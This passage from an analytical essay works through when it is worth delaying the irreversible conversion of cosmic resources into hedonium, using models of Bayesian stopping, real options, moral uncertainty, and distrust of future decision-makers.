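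A trial would yield other information that is easier to get and more likely to carry over, such as how much energy the hardware uses, how long it lasts and how much of the matter its builders can recover. Those results could change her decision too. If the hardware needed four times as much energy as she had expected, and energy limited the amount of pleasure, conversion would be worth 0.25 even under the right theory, and the alternative use would be better whatever the truth about consciousness.

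## How long is it worth waiting if the answer may never come?

The longest waits calculated so far, such as the 910 million years in the running example, assume that the owner knows when she will learn the answer. Nobody can give her a date for a question about consciousness. At best, she can estimate the chance that somebody will answer it in a given year, and that chance may be zero.

### A yearly chance of news

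Suppose the yearly chance of an answer, the resolution rate μ, never changes. If μ is 1 in 1,000, the average wait is 1,000 years, but the answer could come next year or in 5,000 years. *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition* (2024) includes a model with signals that arrive this way. The decision-maker's credence stays the same until the signal arrives, then jumps to 1 or 0, whichever is correct.

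The owner can decide by looking one year ahead. With probability μ the answer arrives, and each unit of stock is then worth 0.72 on average instead of 0.6, a gain of 0.12. Meanwhile the stock loses a fraction ρ of its value, which costs her 0.6ρ. She should hold while

0.12μ > 0.6ρ, that is, while μ > 5ρ.

A calculation over the whole wait gives the same rule. If she holds until the answer comes, the fraction that survives is on average μ / (μ + ρ), so holding is worth 0.72μ / (μ + ρ). That is more than 0.6 exactly when μ is more than 5ρ.

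If disasters destroy the stock at a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, she needs the yearly chance of an answer to be higher than 1 in 2,000. If she loses only the galaxies that expansion puts out of reach, a yearly chance of 1 in a billion is enough.

Not knowing the date does her no harm by itself. She could wait up to 0.182 / ρ years if the date were known, and she can accept a slightly longer average wait of 0.2 / ρ years if it is random. An answer that comes a century early saves more of the stock than an answer a century late loses, because less of the stock remains by the later century.

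With the other payoffs, the rule becomes

μ / ρ > [p − (1 − p)s] / [(1 − p)(a + s)],

where p is her credence, a is the value of the alternative use and s is the harm done under a wrong theory. If the answer settles only the theory of consciousness, the gain is 0.06 and she needs μ to be more than 10ρ.

### Waiting without end

If μ is 1 in 1,000 and ρ is 1 in 100,000, their ratio is 100, far above 5, so the owner holds. If nothing has arrived a year later, the ratio is still 100 and she holds again. After 10,000 years without an answer, she has exactly as much reason to wait as she had on the first day.

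If the question really had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being settled each year, the chance of getting no answer in 10,000 years would be about 1 in 22,000. Long before then, a sensible person would suspect that her figure for μ was wrong. But the rule treats μ as known, so someone following it can never draw that conclusion.

This does no damage if the question has an answer, because somebody eventually finds it, and the policy is worth about 0.71 on average. If the question has no answer, holding still looks right to her every year, so she holds until the whole stock is wasted. At a loss rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, 37 per cent of the stock's value survives 100,000 years and less than a hundredth of one per cent survives a million.

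### Learning from failed inquiry

The remedy is for her to allow that the question may be unanswerable, and McClelland's "epistemic wall" gives her good reason to. Let q be her credence that it is answerable, and μ the yearly rate at which an answer would arrive if it is. The chance of an answer next year is then qμ, and q should fall with each year of failed inquiry.

Economists have a standard model for this, set out in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Cripps, Keller and Rady, 2003). An agent chooses between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one that is either bad, and never pays, or good, and starts to pay after a random delay. The longer she tries the risky option without a payoff, the less she believes it is good, and at some point she gives it up permanently. By Bayes' rule, while no payoff has arrived, her belief q that the option is good changes over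 a short time dt by −λq(1 − q)dt, where λ is the rate at which a good option produces its first payoff. The owner's credence that the question is answerable obeys the same equation with μ in place of λ, so t years without an answer multiply the odds that it is answerable by e^(−μt).

She should stop holding when qμ falls to 5ρ. Suppose she starts with q at 0.5, μ is 1 in 1,000 and ρ is 1 in 100,000. She then stops when q reaches 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19, and reaching those odds takes

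ln(19) / 0.001 ≈ 2,900 years.

If the only loss from waiting is Ord's one part in 5 billion a year, waiting is worthwhile until q falls to one in a million, which takes about 13,800 years. If an answer were guaranteed, she could wait 910 million years. She stops much sooner because by then she is nearly certain that no answer is coming, even though almost nothing has been lost.

Looking one year ahead is still enough here. While nothing arrives, q only falls, so once another year of holding is not worthwhile, no later year will be. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) proves a similar result for what it calls monotone search problems, in which the best rule is to look only one step ahead and stop at a cut-off. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, find the same pattern in a research race whose experiments give immediate results. Investment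 continues until the racers' belief that the innovation is feasible drops to a threshold, then stops permanently.

Information could be extremely valuable to someone who had it, but trying to get it is worth much less because the attempt may well fail. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, makes this point about whether humanity should prevent its own extinction. Knowing the truth today would be worth 0.12 to the owner, but with ρ at 1 in 100,000, holding for up to 2,900 years raises her expected value only from 0.6 to about 0.645. If the question has no answer, the wait loses about 3 per cent of the stock.

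When she finally gives up, her credence in the favoured theory is still 0.6, because the failed inquiry made her doubt that the question can be answered but gave her no evidence about the slab. If she goes by expected value alone, she then converts everything on the same evidence she had at the start.

### What the stopping date depends on

The next table keeps q at 0.5 and μ at 1 in 1,000 and changes the payoffs.

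| Case | Holding requires a yearly chance of news above | Longest wait if ρ is 1 in 100,000 | Longest wait if she loses only galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 5ρ | 2,900 years | 13,800 years |
| Credence of 0.95 | 63ρ | none | 11,300 years |
| Wrong theory means suffering | 1.25ρ | 4,400 years | 15,200 years |
| Second design worth 0.9 if the first fails | 1.7ρ | 4,100 years | 14,900 years |
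| Almost worthless alternative | 1,500ρ | none | 8,100 years |

In the last column the payoffs hardly matter, since even the enthusiast who thinks ordinary lives are nearly worthless should wait for thousands of years. In the second-to-last column, whether she should wait at all depends on the payoffs.

How long the owner in the running example waits also depends on her starting credence. With ρ at 1 in 100,000, she waits only about 750 years if she starts with q at 0.1 instead of 0.5, and about 5,100 years if she starts at 0.9.

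Raising or lowering μ can shorten the wait. If μ is 1 in 100, she gives up after about 530 years, because a question that easy should have been answered by then. If μ is 1 in 10,000, she shouldn't wait at all, because the chance of an answer in any year is too small to justify the loss. The wait is longest, about 5,600 years, when μ is near 1 in 4,400. A higher loss rate can also remove the reason to wait. At 1 in 10,000 a year, waiting exactly breaks even on the first day for the owner with μ at 1 in 1,000 and q at 0.5.

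All of this counts only years in which someone is researching the question. In the model of Cripps and colleagues, the agent's belief does not change while she uses the safe option, and the owner would likewise learn nothing from a thousand years without research. They also show that several agents who can watch each other's results experiment too little, because each prefers to rely on the others' experiments. Owners of neighbouring galaxies would have the same incentive. Bergemann and Hege (2005), in *The Financing of Innovation*, study research projects that may take an unknown time and may never succeed, and find that outside funding stops too early. If funding for research on consciousness ended, μ would be zero whether or not the question had an answer, and the owner would gain nothing by waiting.

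### If research can deliver only one of the two answers

A false theory may be easier to settle than a true one. Brain research could show that the owner's design leaves out something that pleasure needs, while no experiment might ever show that the slab does feel pleasure. The analysis so far has assumed that true and false theories are equally easy to settle, so the owner could learn nothing about which she has from the lack of an answer. Suppose instead that research can only refute the favoured theory, with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 if it is false and none if it is true.

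Each year without news is now weak evidence for the theory. If ρ is 1 in 100,000, her credence rises from 0.6 to about 0.97 over 3,000 years, and she then converts because she has too little doubt about the theory to justify more waiting. She stops waiting even though she never doubts that the question is answerable.

Now suppose instead that research can only confirm the theory. Her best plan is to hold the matter for up to about 5,900 years, convert it if confirmation comes, and otherwise choose the alternative use. This plan is worth about 0.71, against 0.6 for converting today. Waiting is valuable because her credence falls if she hears nothing, and after about 1,250 years it is below 0.3, where the alternative becomes the better bet. If she only compared converting now with waiting one year, she would wrongly convert now, because neither a confirmation nor a year of silence would change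 her choice.

Cripps and colleagues also focus on the difference between planning ahead and looking one step ahead. With payoffs of 0.3 for the safe option and 1 for a good risky one, their short-sighted agent abandons the risky option once her belief that it is good drops below 0.3. Their far-sighted agent continues until that belief drops to about 0.004, if she discounts the future at a hundredth of the rate at which a good risky option pays off.

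Nobody knows what kind of evidence about consciousness could exist, so the owner can't tell whether waiting without an answer should raise their confidence, lower it or leave it unchanged.

### A fixed fact is not like a moving price

Readers who know the investment literature might reach for a different tool. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) studied when to undertake an irreversible project whose benefits and cost keep changing, and Dixit and Pindyck made a version of that model the standard one. A firm can pay a cost I at any time for a project worth V. The value V drifts and fluctuates like a share price, with volatility σ. The firm should invest once V reaches

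V* = I × b / (b − 1),

where

b = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}.

Here r is the interest rate and δ is the yearly return the firm forgoes by not yet owning the project. If r and δ are both 4 per cent and the volatility σ is 20 per cent, b is 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If σ is 40 per cent, it should wait until V is about 3.7 times I, and if σ is 10 per cent, about 1.4 times. As σ approaches zero, V* falls to I, and the firm has no reason to wait once the project is worth its cost.

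The owner can't find a threshold just by substituting her expected value of conversion for V and guessing a volatility, because the two change for different reasons. V changes because the world does. Demand for widgets rises and falls, so a firm that waits will see a different price next year even if nobody does any research. Whether a particular arrangement of chips feels pleasure doesn't change over time, so the owner's credence changes only when she gets new evidence.

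She also cannot expect her credence to rise, since the average of her possible later credences is her present one. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which concerns when AI agents should pass a decision upward, proves this for beliefs updated by Bayes' rule. The total movement of a credence is also limited. If it starts at 0.6, the squares of its later changes add up on average to at most 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, however long she waits, whereas a price can fluctuate forever. If no evidence ever comes, the total is zero and the option to wait is worth nothing.

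Some newer models treat the unknown as a fixed fact. In *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous, 2023), a government can make one permanent cut in emissions. The social costs of pollution fluctuate around a trend that is either upward or downward, and the government doesn't know which. It watches the costs, updates its belief, and acts once its credence in the upward trend passes a threshold, which rises over time. *An Irreversible Investment Problem with Incomplete Information about Profitability* (2025) has a similar structure, with a firm's profits as the noisy evidence.

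These models fit the owner's problem better than the standard formula does, but in each of them evidence keeps arriving without any effort by the decision-maker. Pollution costs, for example, arrive every year and depend on the trend. In the model of Basei and colleagues, the decision-maker acts earlier on average when the two possible trends are further apart. For the owner, the corresponding gap is the difference between what two theories of consciousness predict she will observe. Functionalism and biological naturalism predict the same results for experiments on people, so the gap between them is zero there, and the idle stock produces no evidence.

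Engineers may keep finding ways to get more of the intended computation from each unit of energy. As long as that yield grows faster than the stock shrinks, waiting is worthwhile even if she learns nothing about consciousness. This reason to wait disappears as the hardware nears its physical limits.

### Where a figure for μ would come from

The 1 in 1,000 figure behind these results is invented, but other hard questions could be a starting point for finding evidence. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected conjectures that Wikipedia mentions and recorded when people proposed and resolved them. The share still open falls roughly exponentially, with a half-life of 117 years, or a resolution rate of about 1 in 170 a year. AI Impacts warns that the conjectures people remember may not be typical.

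The comparison with consciousness is weak in any case, because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof and there is no agreed test for experience. Even in mathematics the old rate may no longer hold. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that on August 1 OpenAI credited an unreleased model with ten further mathematical advances, including solutions to three problems that Paul Erdős posed. If AI systems also speed up research on consciousness, μ could rise sharply, but only for the part of the problem that experiments can address.

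Expert forecasts are the other obvious source, such as Koch's lost bet with Chalmers. If Koch thought he had at least an even chance of winning within the 25 years, that implies a μ of at least 2.8 per cent a year for the question they bet on. Someone who had accepted that rate and given even odds that the question was answerable should have lowered q to one third by 2023. But she could just as well have kept q at one half and decided that μ was much smaller. She can't tell from silence alone whether a question is slow or impossible, and the two lead to very different stopping dates.

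She could try to avoid choosing μ by using a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After n failures and no successes, it puts the chance of success on the next try at 1 / (n + 2). If each year counts as one try, starting today, she holds until n is about 1 / (5ρ). But Laplace's rule leaves out the possibility that success is impossible. If she gives that possibility even odds and otherwise uses his rule, the chance of success next year becomes 1 / (n + 2)², which shrinks far faster.

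| Assumption about the chance of news | Longest wait, ρ of 1 in 10,000 | Longest wait, ρ of 1 in 100,000 | Longest wait, loss of galaxies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly answerable, 1 in 1,000 a year | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| Even odds of being answerable, 1 in 1,000 a year if so | none | 2,900 years | 13,800 years |
| Even odds, at the rate for conjectures if so | 400 years | 800 years | 2,600 years |
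| Laplace's rule | 2,000 years | 20,000 years | 1 billion years |
| Even odds, with Laplace's rule if so | 40 years | 140 years | 31,600 years |

All five rows use the same payoffs and credence in the favoured theory. They differ only in how they represent ignorance about when an answer might come, and nobody has evidence that would single out one of them. Excluding the no-limit row, the longest wait in the last column is nearly 400,000 times the shortest.

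How high a chance of an answer she needs depends on what she loses by waiting. If expansion is her only loss, she should hold whenever her overall chance of an answer next year is above 1 in a billion, and she would have to be very confident in McClelland's wall to put it lower. On those assumptions the case for holding today is strong, even though she can't say when it will end. At a disaster rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, she has to justify a chance above 1 in 2,000, and neither optimists nor pessimists about consciousness research have the evidence to settle whether she can.

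Using a range of probabilities instead of a single one does not make it clearer when to stop waiting. In *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022) study someone who gathers evidence before an irreversible act and guards against the worst of the probabilities she considers possible. Compared with someone who holds a single probability, she tends to gather evidence for too long when her uncertainty is modest. When it is large, she may stop too early, and may even leave the moment of stopping partly to chance.

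## Does the reasoning hold when the doubt concerns values and later people will decide?

Even if brain research proved that the slab feels intense pleasure, the owner would still have a doubt. Her credence of 0.6 includes the judgment that pleasure is what matters, which she holds with a credence of 0.85 and which no measurement of the slab can test. If she keeps the matter for centuries while people think about that judgment, somebody else will make the final choice.

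### What an answer about values is worth

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) estimate the value of answers to moral questions the way decision theorists estimate the value of a weather forecast. They use "moral information" to mean anything that ought to change a person's confidence in a basic moral claim, such as an argument, an intuition or an experience.

In one of their examples, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give away. A malaria charity would use it to add 100,000 years of healthy human life. A campaign against battery cages would use it to free 380 million hens for a year each. She thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that freeing a hen for a year is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year, and a 99 per cent chance that it is worth nothing. The campaign's expected value is 38,000 years, so she should fund the malaria charity. If she could learn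 the truth first, she would have a 1 per cent chance of switching to the campaign and gaining 3.7 million years. The average gain is 37,000 years, which would cost $3.7 million through the malaria charity. If she had to pay for the research out of the $10 million, she should spend up to 27 per cent of it on finding out.

Philosophical advice can be wrong, so MacAskill and colleagues repeat the calculation for different levels of reliability. If the balance of philosophical opinion is right 90 per cent of the time, it is worth $2.3 million to her. At 75 per cent it is worth about $300,000, and at 70 per cent it is worth nothing, because she would fund the malaria charity whatever the philosophers said.

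The owner of the stock can do the same calculation, assuming that her 0.85 credence that pleasure is what matters does not depend on whether the slab feels anything. An inquiry that settled only whether pleasure is what matters would give her a 15 per cent chance of learning that it isn't and saving the alternative use, so quasi-option value would be 0.15 × 0.3β = 0.045β. Waiting would be better than converting now only if β were above about 0.93. Quasi-option value is much lower if the inquiry is fallible. The inquiry has to be right more than about 89 per cent of the time before a verdict against pleasure would change her mind, and at 90 per cent it is worth only 0.005β. Philosophers have argued about hedonism for more than two thousand years, so inquiry seems unlikely to be that reliable.

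Her confidence matters more than their reliability, though. MacAskill and colleagues point out that every past generation committed terrible wrongs because of false moral views, and that it would be very surprising if ours were the first to have even broadly the right ones. An owner who accepted this might lower her confidence from 0.85 to 0.6. Converting now would then be worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 0.43, and a perfect answer about pleasure would be worth 0.12β. She would wait if β were above about 0.78, and even an inquiry that was right 70 per cent of the time could change her decision.

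### When later people simply want something else

Economists have mostly asked a different question about values, which is what to do if later generations have different tastes. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, consider a fixed stock of a resource such as oil. At some unknown date, the benefit of using it will be multiplied by a number above or below one. If the expected multiplier is exactly one, the best plan is the same as if tastes could never change. Planners have a reason to save more only if they expect later people to want the resource more on average.

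Suppose oil can be used at two dates, the benefit at each date is the square root of the amount used, and there is no discounting. The best plan then uses half the oil now. If later benefits will be multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal odds, the best plan still uses half, because the multiplier averages 1. If the probability of 1.5 rises to three in four, the average rises to 1.25, and the planner should keep about 61 per cent for later.

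New information has no value in this model because the oil has only one use. People alive after the change will want to use up the remaining oil at the best rate, and multiplying every benefit by the same number does not alter that rate. The result applies especially to moral doubt, because the owner cannot expect to become more convinced on average. Her doubts about the worth of pleasure therefore always balance out in the way Beltratti and colleagues describe, and they give her no reason to hold matter back unless it has another use.

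It does, and the second model in the same paper is closer to her problem. In that model, people benefit both from consuming the resource and from leaving it in place, as they do with a forest, and only the value of the standing forest may change. Beltratti and colleagues show that the amount preserved before anyone knows the outcome can be larger or smaller than if tastes were fixed, depending on the odds. They found the balanced case difficult to analyse, but their reasoning seems to settle it. Suppose an acre is worth 10 as timber and 10 if it stands for ever, but the second figure will soon become 15 or 5, with equal odds. Somebody who keeps the acre will have 15 in one case and can fell it for 10 in the other, an average of 12.5. Here the balanced doubt favours keeping the acre, because the news can change what people do with it.

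According to *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992), uncertainty about future preferences can be a powerful reason to conserve, and under certain conditions has the same effect as a lower discount rate. Ayong Le Kama and Schubert (2004), in *Growth, Environment and Uncertain Future Preferences*, show that the answer is less simple if the benefit of consumption depends on the state of the environment. The best policy then depends on how impatient people are, how fast nature recovers, its initial condition, when tastes will change, and in which direction they are expected to move. If the date of the change is known and far away, the best policy for the near future is almost the same as if tastes were not going to change.

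These economists don't need to decide whether later tastes are better than ours, but the owner does. Suppose she is certain that pleasure is what matters, that the slab would feel it and that waiting loses nothing, but she expects a 40 per cent chance that her descendants will stop caring about pleasure and choose ordinary lives. If she wants to respect whatever people come to value, that chance is a reason to wait and leave them the choice. If she thinks they would be making a mistake, it is a reason to convert now. Converting today is worth 1 to her, while leaving the decision to them is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72, where 0.3 is the value she puts on ordinary lives.

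### Whose units?

Moral doubt also raises a difficulty that doubt about consciousness does not. If the slab feels nothing, the alternative use is still worth 0.3, measured by pleasure. But if pleasure is not what matters, that measure is wrong, and the owner needs another way to value ordinary lives.

Suppose all of her 0.4 of doubt is moral. On the rival theory, conversion is worth 0 and the alternative use is worth k. On the favoured theory, they are worth 1 and 0.3, as before.

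| k | Convert now | Alternative use now | Hold, then learn | Holding wins when β exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.61β | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.72β | 0.833 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.58 | 1.0β | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.38 | 1.8β | 0.767 |
| 30 | 0.6 | 12.18 | 12.6β | 0.967 |

If she has to choose today, she should convert at k = 0.3. At k = 3 she should choose ordinary lives, by more than two to one, although she still thinks hedonism is probably true. The two immediate choices are about equally good at k = 1.05, and holding is most attractive near that point. Far from that point, so much more is at stake under one theory that learning which is true adds little in proportion.

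There are several natural ways to choose k, and they disagree. She could assume that both theories put the same value on an ordinary life and differ only about hedonium, which gives the running example's 0.3. She could instead assume that they agree about the pleasure in an ordinary life, worth 0.3, but that on the rival theory the friendship, knowledge and achievement in it are worth nine times as much again. That gives 3. (The rival must also hold that pleasure is worth nothing without those other things, or conversion would not be worth 0.)

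Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, describe methods that compare moral theories using only the spread of values each assigns to the options. One method sets the gap between the best and worst options equal for every theory. With idle matter worth 0, that makes k equal to 1, and converting and not converting are almost tied. Another method equalizes the variance, which gives a k of about 0.89 for the three options of idling, converting and the alternative use, so conversion wins by a small margin. That result would change if she added a fourth option, a known weakness of this approach.

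MacAskill and colleagues found the same problem in arguments about eating meat. Suppose that on the ordinary view human welfare counts 10,000 times as much as animal welfare, and that someone also has some credence in the view that they count equally. This second view could give animal welfare the weight that the ordinary view gives human welfare, or give human welfare the weight that the ordinary view gives animal welfare. In the first version, eating a chicken might be a grave wrong, so a small credence is enough to forbid it. In the second, it is a trivial wrong that the pleasure of the meal can easily outweigh. MacAskill and colleagues think that both versions are legitimate theories, and that a person can divide her credence between them.

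If the owner does this, the larger scale has most of the influence. If she has a credence of 0.2 in a rival at k = 0.3 and 0.2 in a rival at k = 3, the alternative use is worth 0.84 today, so she should prefer it to conversion. Holding is worth 1.26β, which is more than either if β is above two thirds.

Some philosophers say that no such comparison between moral theories is possible. If they are right, the figures in the table are meaningless, but this weakens the case for holding less than the case for either immediate act. If waiting loses nothing and she will learn which theory is true, holding is as good as converting if the favoured theory is true, and as good as the alternative use if the rival is true. She needs to compare units between the theories only to decide how much loss to accept. Even then, an owner who expects to keep more than 83.3 per cent of the stock's value should hold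 for a wide range of k, from 0.3 to 4.8.

### Large numbers

So far the rule has not depended on the number of galaxies, because under both theories value is proportional to the stock. Greaves and Ord drop that assumption. They compare the total view, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's well-being, with others such as the average view and views on which only people who already exist count. They weight the value of an outcome under each theory by a person's credence in that theory and add up the results.

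One of their cases is an action that makes the present generation slightly better off but brings a small chance of extinction. On the total view, the possible loss grows without limit as the number of possible future people grows, while the gain on every rival theory that favours the action stays below some ceiling. So for anyone with any credence in the total view, however small, that view decides the matter if the number of possible future people is large enough.

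An enthusiast for hedonium could borrow this argument. Suppose the owner has a credence of only 0.01 in hedonism, with value proportional to resources. The other 0.99 is in a rival theory on which hedonium is worthless and the best possible future is worth no more than 1,000 galaxies of it. With 20 billion galaxies, converting everything has an expected value of 200 million galaxies. Ordinary lives everywhere would be worth about 60 million, nearly all of it from the 1 per cent credence in hedonism. She should convert, although she is 99 per cent sure that the result would be worthless. Learning the truth would gain her about 990 galaxies on average, or five parts in a million. At Ord's rate of loss from cosmic expansion she could afford to wait about 25,000 years for the answer, but at a yearly risk of disaster of 1 in 10,000, less than three weeks. (She could also set a few thousand galaxies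 aside for the rival theory, but that means dividing the stock.)

By the same arithmetic, a view that condemns the plan can block it even when the owner thinks the view is very unlikely to be true. If she has a credence of 0.001 in a view on which conversion is a desecration worth −1,000, the value of converting drops by 1, from 0.6 to about −0.4. Greaves and Ord discuss theories like this, calling them "hysterical" because everything matters a million times more on them than seems natural. They respond by giving such theories very low credence. That is sensible, but the owner's decision then depends on exactly how low, and she has little basis for settling that. Greaves and Ord expect some readers to conclude that something is wrong with weighing theories by expected value at all, and they admit some sympathy with those readers.

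### Who decides later?

MacAskill and colleagues note that their formula applies to a "perfectly rational and enkratic agent", one who always does what she judges best. An ice-cream seller who knows he is too lazy to rent a stall, for example, gains nothing from a weather forecast. The calculations so far assume that whoever holds the stock when the news arrives will use it as well as the owner would.

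*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, an EA Forum post about human extinction, argues against relying on later people to correct a bad future. Some people argue that humanity should survive even if its future might be bad, because later generations will know more and can always decide to stop. According to the post, people in a dystopia would probably lack the power or the will to stop, since otherwise it would not be a dystopia. The post quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who expect most of the harm in the future to come from indifferent or malicious agents, whose decisions would be worse than ours. It also quotes Lukas Gloor, who says that if careful altruists end up in control, most of the bad futures will already have been averted. Leaving the decision to later people therefore helps mainly in futures where it is least needed.

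How much this weakens the case for holding depends on what careless successors would do with the stock. Suppose that waiting loses almost nothing and the news is certain to arrive. With probability g, the people in charge use the news well and the stock is worth 0.72. Otherwise, its value depends on what they do with it.

| What careless successors do | Worth | Holding wins when g exceeds |
|---|---|---|
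| Convert everything, whatever the evidence | 0.6 | 0 |
| Put everything to the alternative use | 0.3 | 71% |
| Waste it all | 0 | 83% |
| Build something that suffers | −0.5 | 90% |

If waiting also loses a tenth of the stock, the second figure rises to 87 per cent and the third to 93. These are high figures to require of people the owner will never meet. They are separate from the chance that a disaster destroys the stock, because in this case everybody survives and the stock is intact.

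The post's argument fits the first row most closely. If successors would convert by default, the news matters only when it shows that the theory is wrong. The value of waiting is then 0.12hβ, where h is the chance that they heed bad news. At h = 0.5, she needs β above 0.91. Successors who have guarded a stock for centuries in order to convert it will not want to hear that the plan was a mistake. MacAskill and colleagues observe that self-serving, conformist and status quo biases already make people slow to change their moral views.

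Gloor concedes part of the case for waiting. Descendants will know more about the world, and a discovery could change how everyone thinks about these risks. Even careful people would have some harm left to prevent. He thinks the option to decide later becomes highly relevant once a person has a reasonably large credence that creating good lives matters as well as preventing suffering, as the owner does at 0.6.

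One commenter on the post replies that careful reflection would not be enough, since many people have horrifying values and might, for instance, accept enormous suffering for the sake of enormous benefits. The commenter adds that the argument for keeping options open works best when the person who keeps them will also use them. Another commenter complains that the title makes a point about extinction sound like a point about option value in general. That complaint is fair, and the difference matters here because letting humanity survive cannot prevent bad successors, whereas an owner who converts the stock puts it beyond their reach if she can protect it.

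So distrust of later people is an argument for acting now, but the same distrust applies to whoever acts now. An earlier generation might have worried about the present owner, and if most holders of great power are careless, she should ask why she would be an exception. Distrust also favours the alternative use as much as it favours conversion, since either would commit the matter before anyone worse could get hold of it.

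Distance makes the problem harder. The post also quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who warns that civilizations spread over astronomical distances may be unable to coordinate. If the probes an owner sends ahead to hold distant galaxies carry settlers, or anything else that can make its own decisions, there will be millions of holders, each able to decide independently.

### When better evidence does harm

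If later decision-makers act badly on new information, it might be better for them not to have it. Kirk (2026), in *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, makes the stronger claim that more precise information can raise the risk of an irreversible disaster even if everyone reasons perfectly.

Kirk imagines players who depend on something that can collapse for good, such as a bank or a government's credit. They cannot see its true condition and must rely on signals. They keep it going while their confidence is above some threshold, but below that they withdraw, which destroys it. Precise signals move beliefs far enough to push some below the threshold, while vague signals move them little. In Kirk's two-player example, a single withdrawal causes the collapse, and if the signals carry no information, both players always continue and the collapse never happens. Kirk concludes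 that players who could choose would prefer vaguer signals.

The inequality holds for people who start on the safe side of the threshold and reverses for those who start on the other side. New information can only lower the chance of survival if people are already confident enough to continue, because it may lead some of them to withdraw, and it can only raise that chance if they already intend to withdraw. Kirk's proof needs the chance of survival to be a concave function of belief around the threshold, but a function with a single step is not concave there.

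The two-player example has a problem too. As the signals become perfect, Kirk's formula for the probability that a sound bank collapses approaches 0, not 1, because the bank's depositors almost never receive a bad signal. If the threshold lies between the signals from sound and unsound banks, collapse becomes certain only for unsound banks, whose depositors are right to withdraw.

If conversion takes the place of collapse, the owner's decision shows both sides of the threshold. At a credence of 0.6, she will certainly convert without news, and perfect news lowers the chance of conversion to 0.6. At a credence of 0.2, she will never convert without news, and perfect news raises the chance to 0.2. Kirk's measure counts only survival, so by that measure learning makes her worse off at 0.2. But the expected value of her decision rises from 0.3 to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. The two measures differ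 because conversion, though irreversible, is a failure only if the theory is wrong.

Evidence can still do harm if the people who act on it ignore part of what is at stake. Suppose the credence is again 0.2 and a wrong theory means suffering worth −0.5. The owner would then convert only at a credence above 0.53, but her successors care nothing about the suffering and convert at anything above 0.3. Without evidence they choose the alternative use, worth 0.3. If they have a test that is right 70 per cent of the time, a favourable result raises their credence to 0.37 and they convert. Counting the suffering, having the test lowers the expected value to about 0.21. Any test between about 63 and 82 per cent reliable makes things worse. A weaker test would not change their decision, and a stronger one is right often enough to offset their disregard for the suffering. The remedy here is a better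 test, which is the reverse of Kirk's advice.

Kirk's rule that one withdrawal is enough has a closer parallel in the millions of separate holders. Suppose ten holders each have a credence of 0.2 in the theory, and any of them could launch probes that convert everything in reach. Each runs its own test, which is 70 per cent reliable, and converts if the result is good. If the theory is wrong, the chance that at least one of them gets a good result is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. With tests that are 99 per cent reliable, it is under 10 per cent. If they instead pooled the results of all ten original tests before anyone acted, they would convert only after six or more good results, which would happen about 5 per cent of the time if the theory were wrong.

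## What reasons for restraint remain if nothing more will be learned?

Suppose the owner becomes certain that nobody will ever find out whether the slab feels pleasure, or whether pleasure is what matters. Quasi-option value is then zero, and waiting only shrinks the stock. If value is proportional to resources, converting everything today has the highest expected value at her credence of 0.6. Many people would still hesitate, and some of their reasons do not depend on learning anything. However, some reasons against converting all the matter do not support leaving it idle.

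### Hedging is not holding

Suppose again that value is the square root of the total the owner achieves, and that she can start the alternative use today. If she converts a share x and devotes the rest to ordinary lives, her expected value is

0.6√(x + 0.3(1 − x)) + 0.4√(0.3(1 − x)).

The best x then satisfies

0.6 × 0.7 / √(0.3 + 0.7x) = 0.4 × 0.3 / √(0.3(1 − x)).

This gives x = 0.162 / 0.21, or about 77 per cent. The divided stock is worth about 0.65, compared with 0.6 for converting everything and 0.55 for converting nothing.

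She uses the other 23 per cent for ordinary lives today, as a hedge. That choice is as irreversible as converting the rest into hedonium. Leaving the 23 per cent idle would not protect her, because idle matter would be worth nothing under either theory. If hedonium were the only use for the matter, she would convert all of it despite her aversion to risk.

Diminishing returns are a reason to hold matter back only if they apply separately at each date, so that pleasure spread over time is worth more than the same amount all at once. Leaving the alternative use aside, an owner with square-root value at each of two dates would convert half the stock now if waiting lost nothing, as with the oil, and two thirds if waiting lost half of what she held back. This is saving, since she already knows what she will do with the remainder. A hedonist who adds up pleasure over time has no reason to save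 in this way.

The hedge also depends on how much value exists elsewhere. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, discusses views on which the value of total well-being grows more and more slowly as it approaches a ceiling. If the universe already contains a great deal of well-being, nobody can change the total by much. Value rises almost in a straight line over such a small change, so someone with such a view should act much as if value were proportional to resources.

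In the square-root example, suppose that distant aliens have well-being equal to a fraction B of what the whole stock could produce, whichever theory is true. The best share to convert becomes 0.77 + 2.57B, so if B is 9 per cent or more, the owner should convert everything. It seems absurd that her decision should depend on how happy distant aliens are. She could instead be averse only to risk in the value she produces herself, but then she would have to explain why it matters who produces the value.

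The size of the hedge also depends on how much the alternative is worth. If ordinary lives are worth 0.001 instead of 0.3, she should keep only about 0.04 per cent of the stock for them, which is still about 9 million of the 20 billion galaxies within reach.

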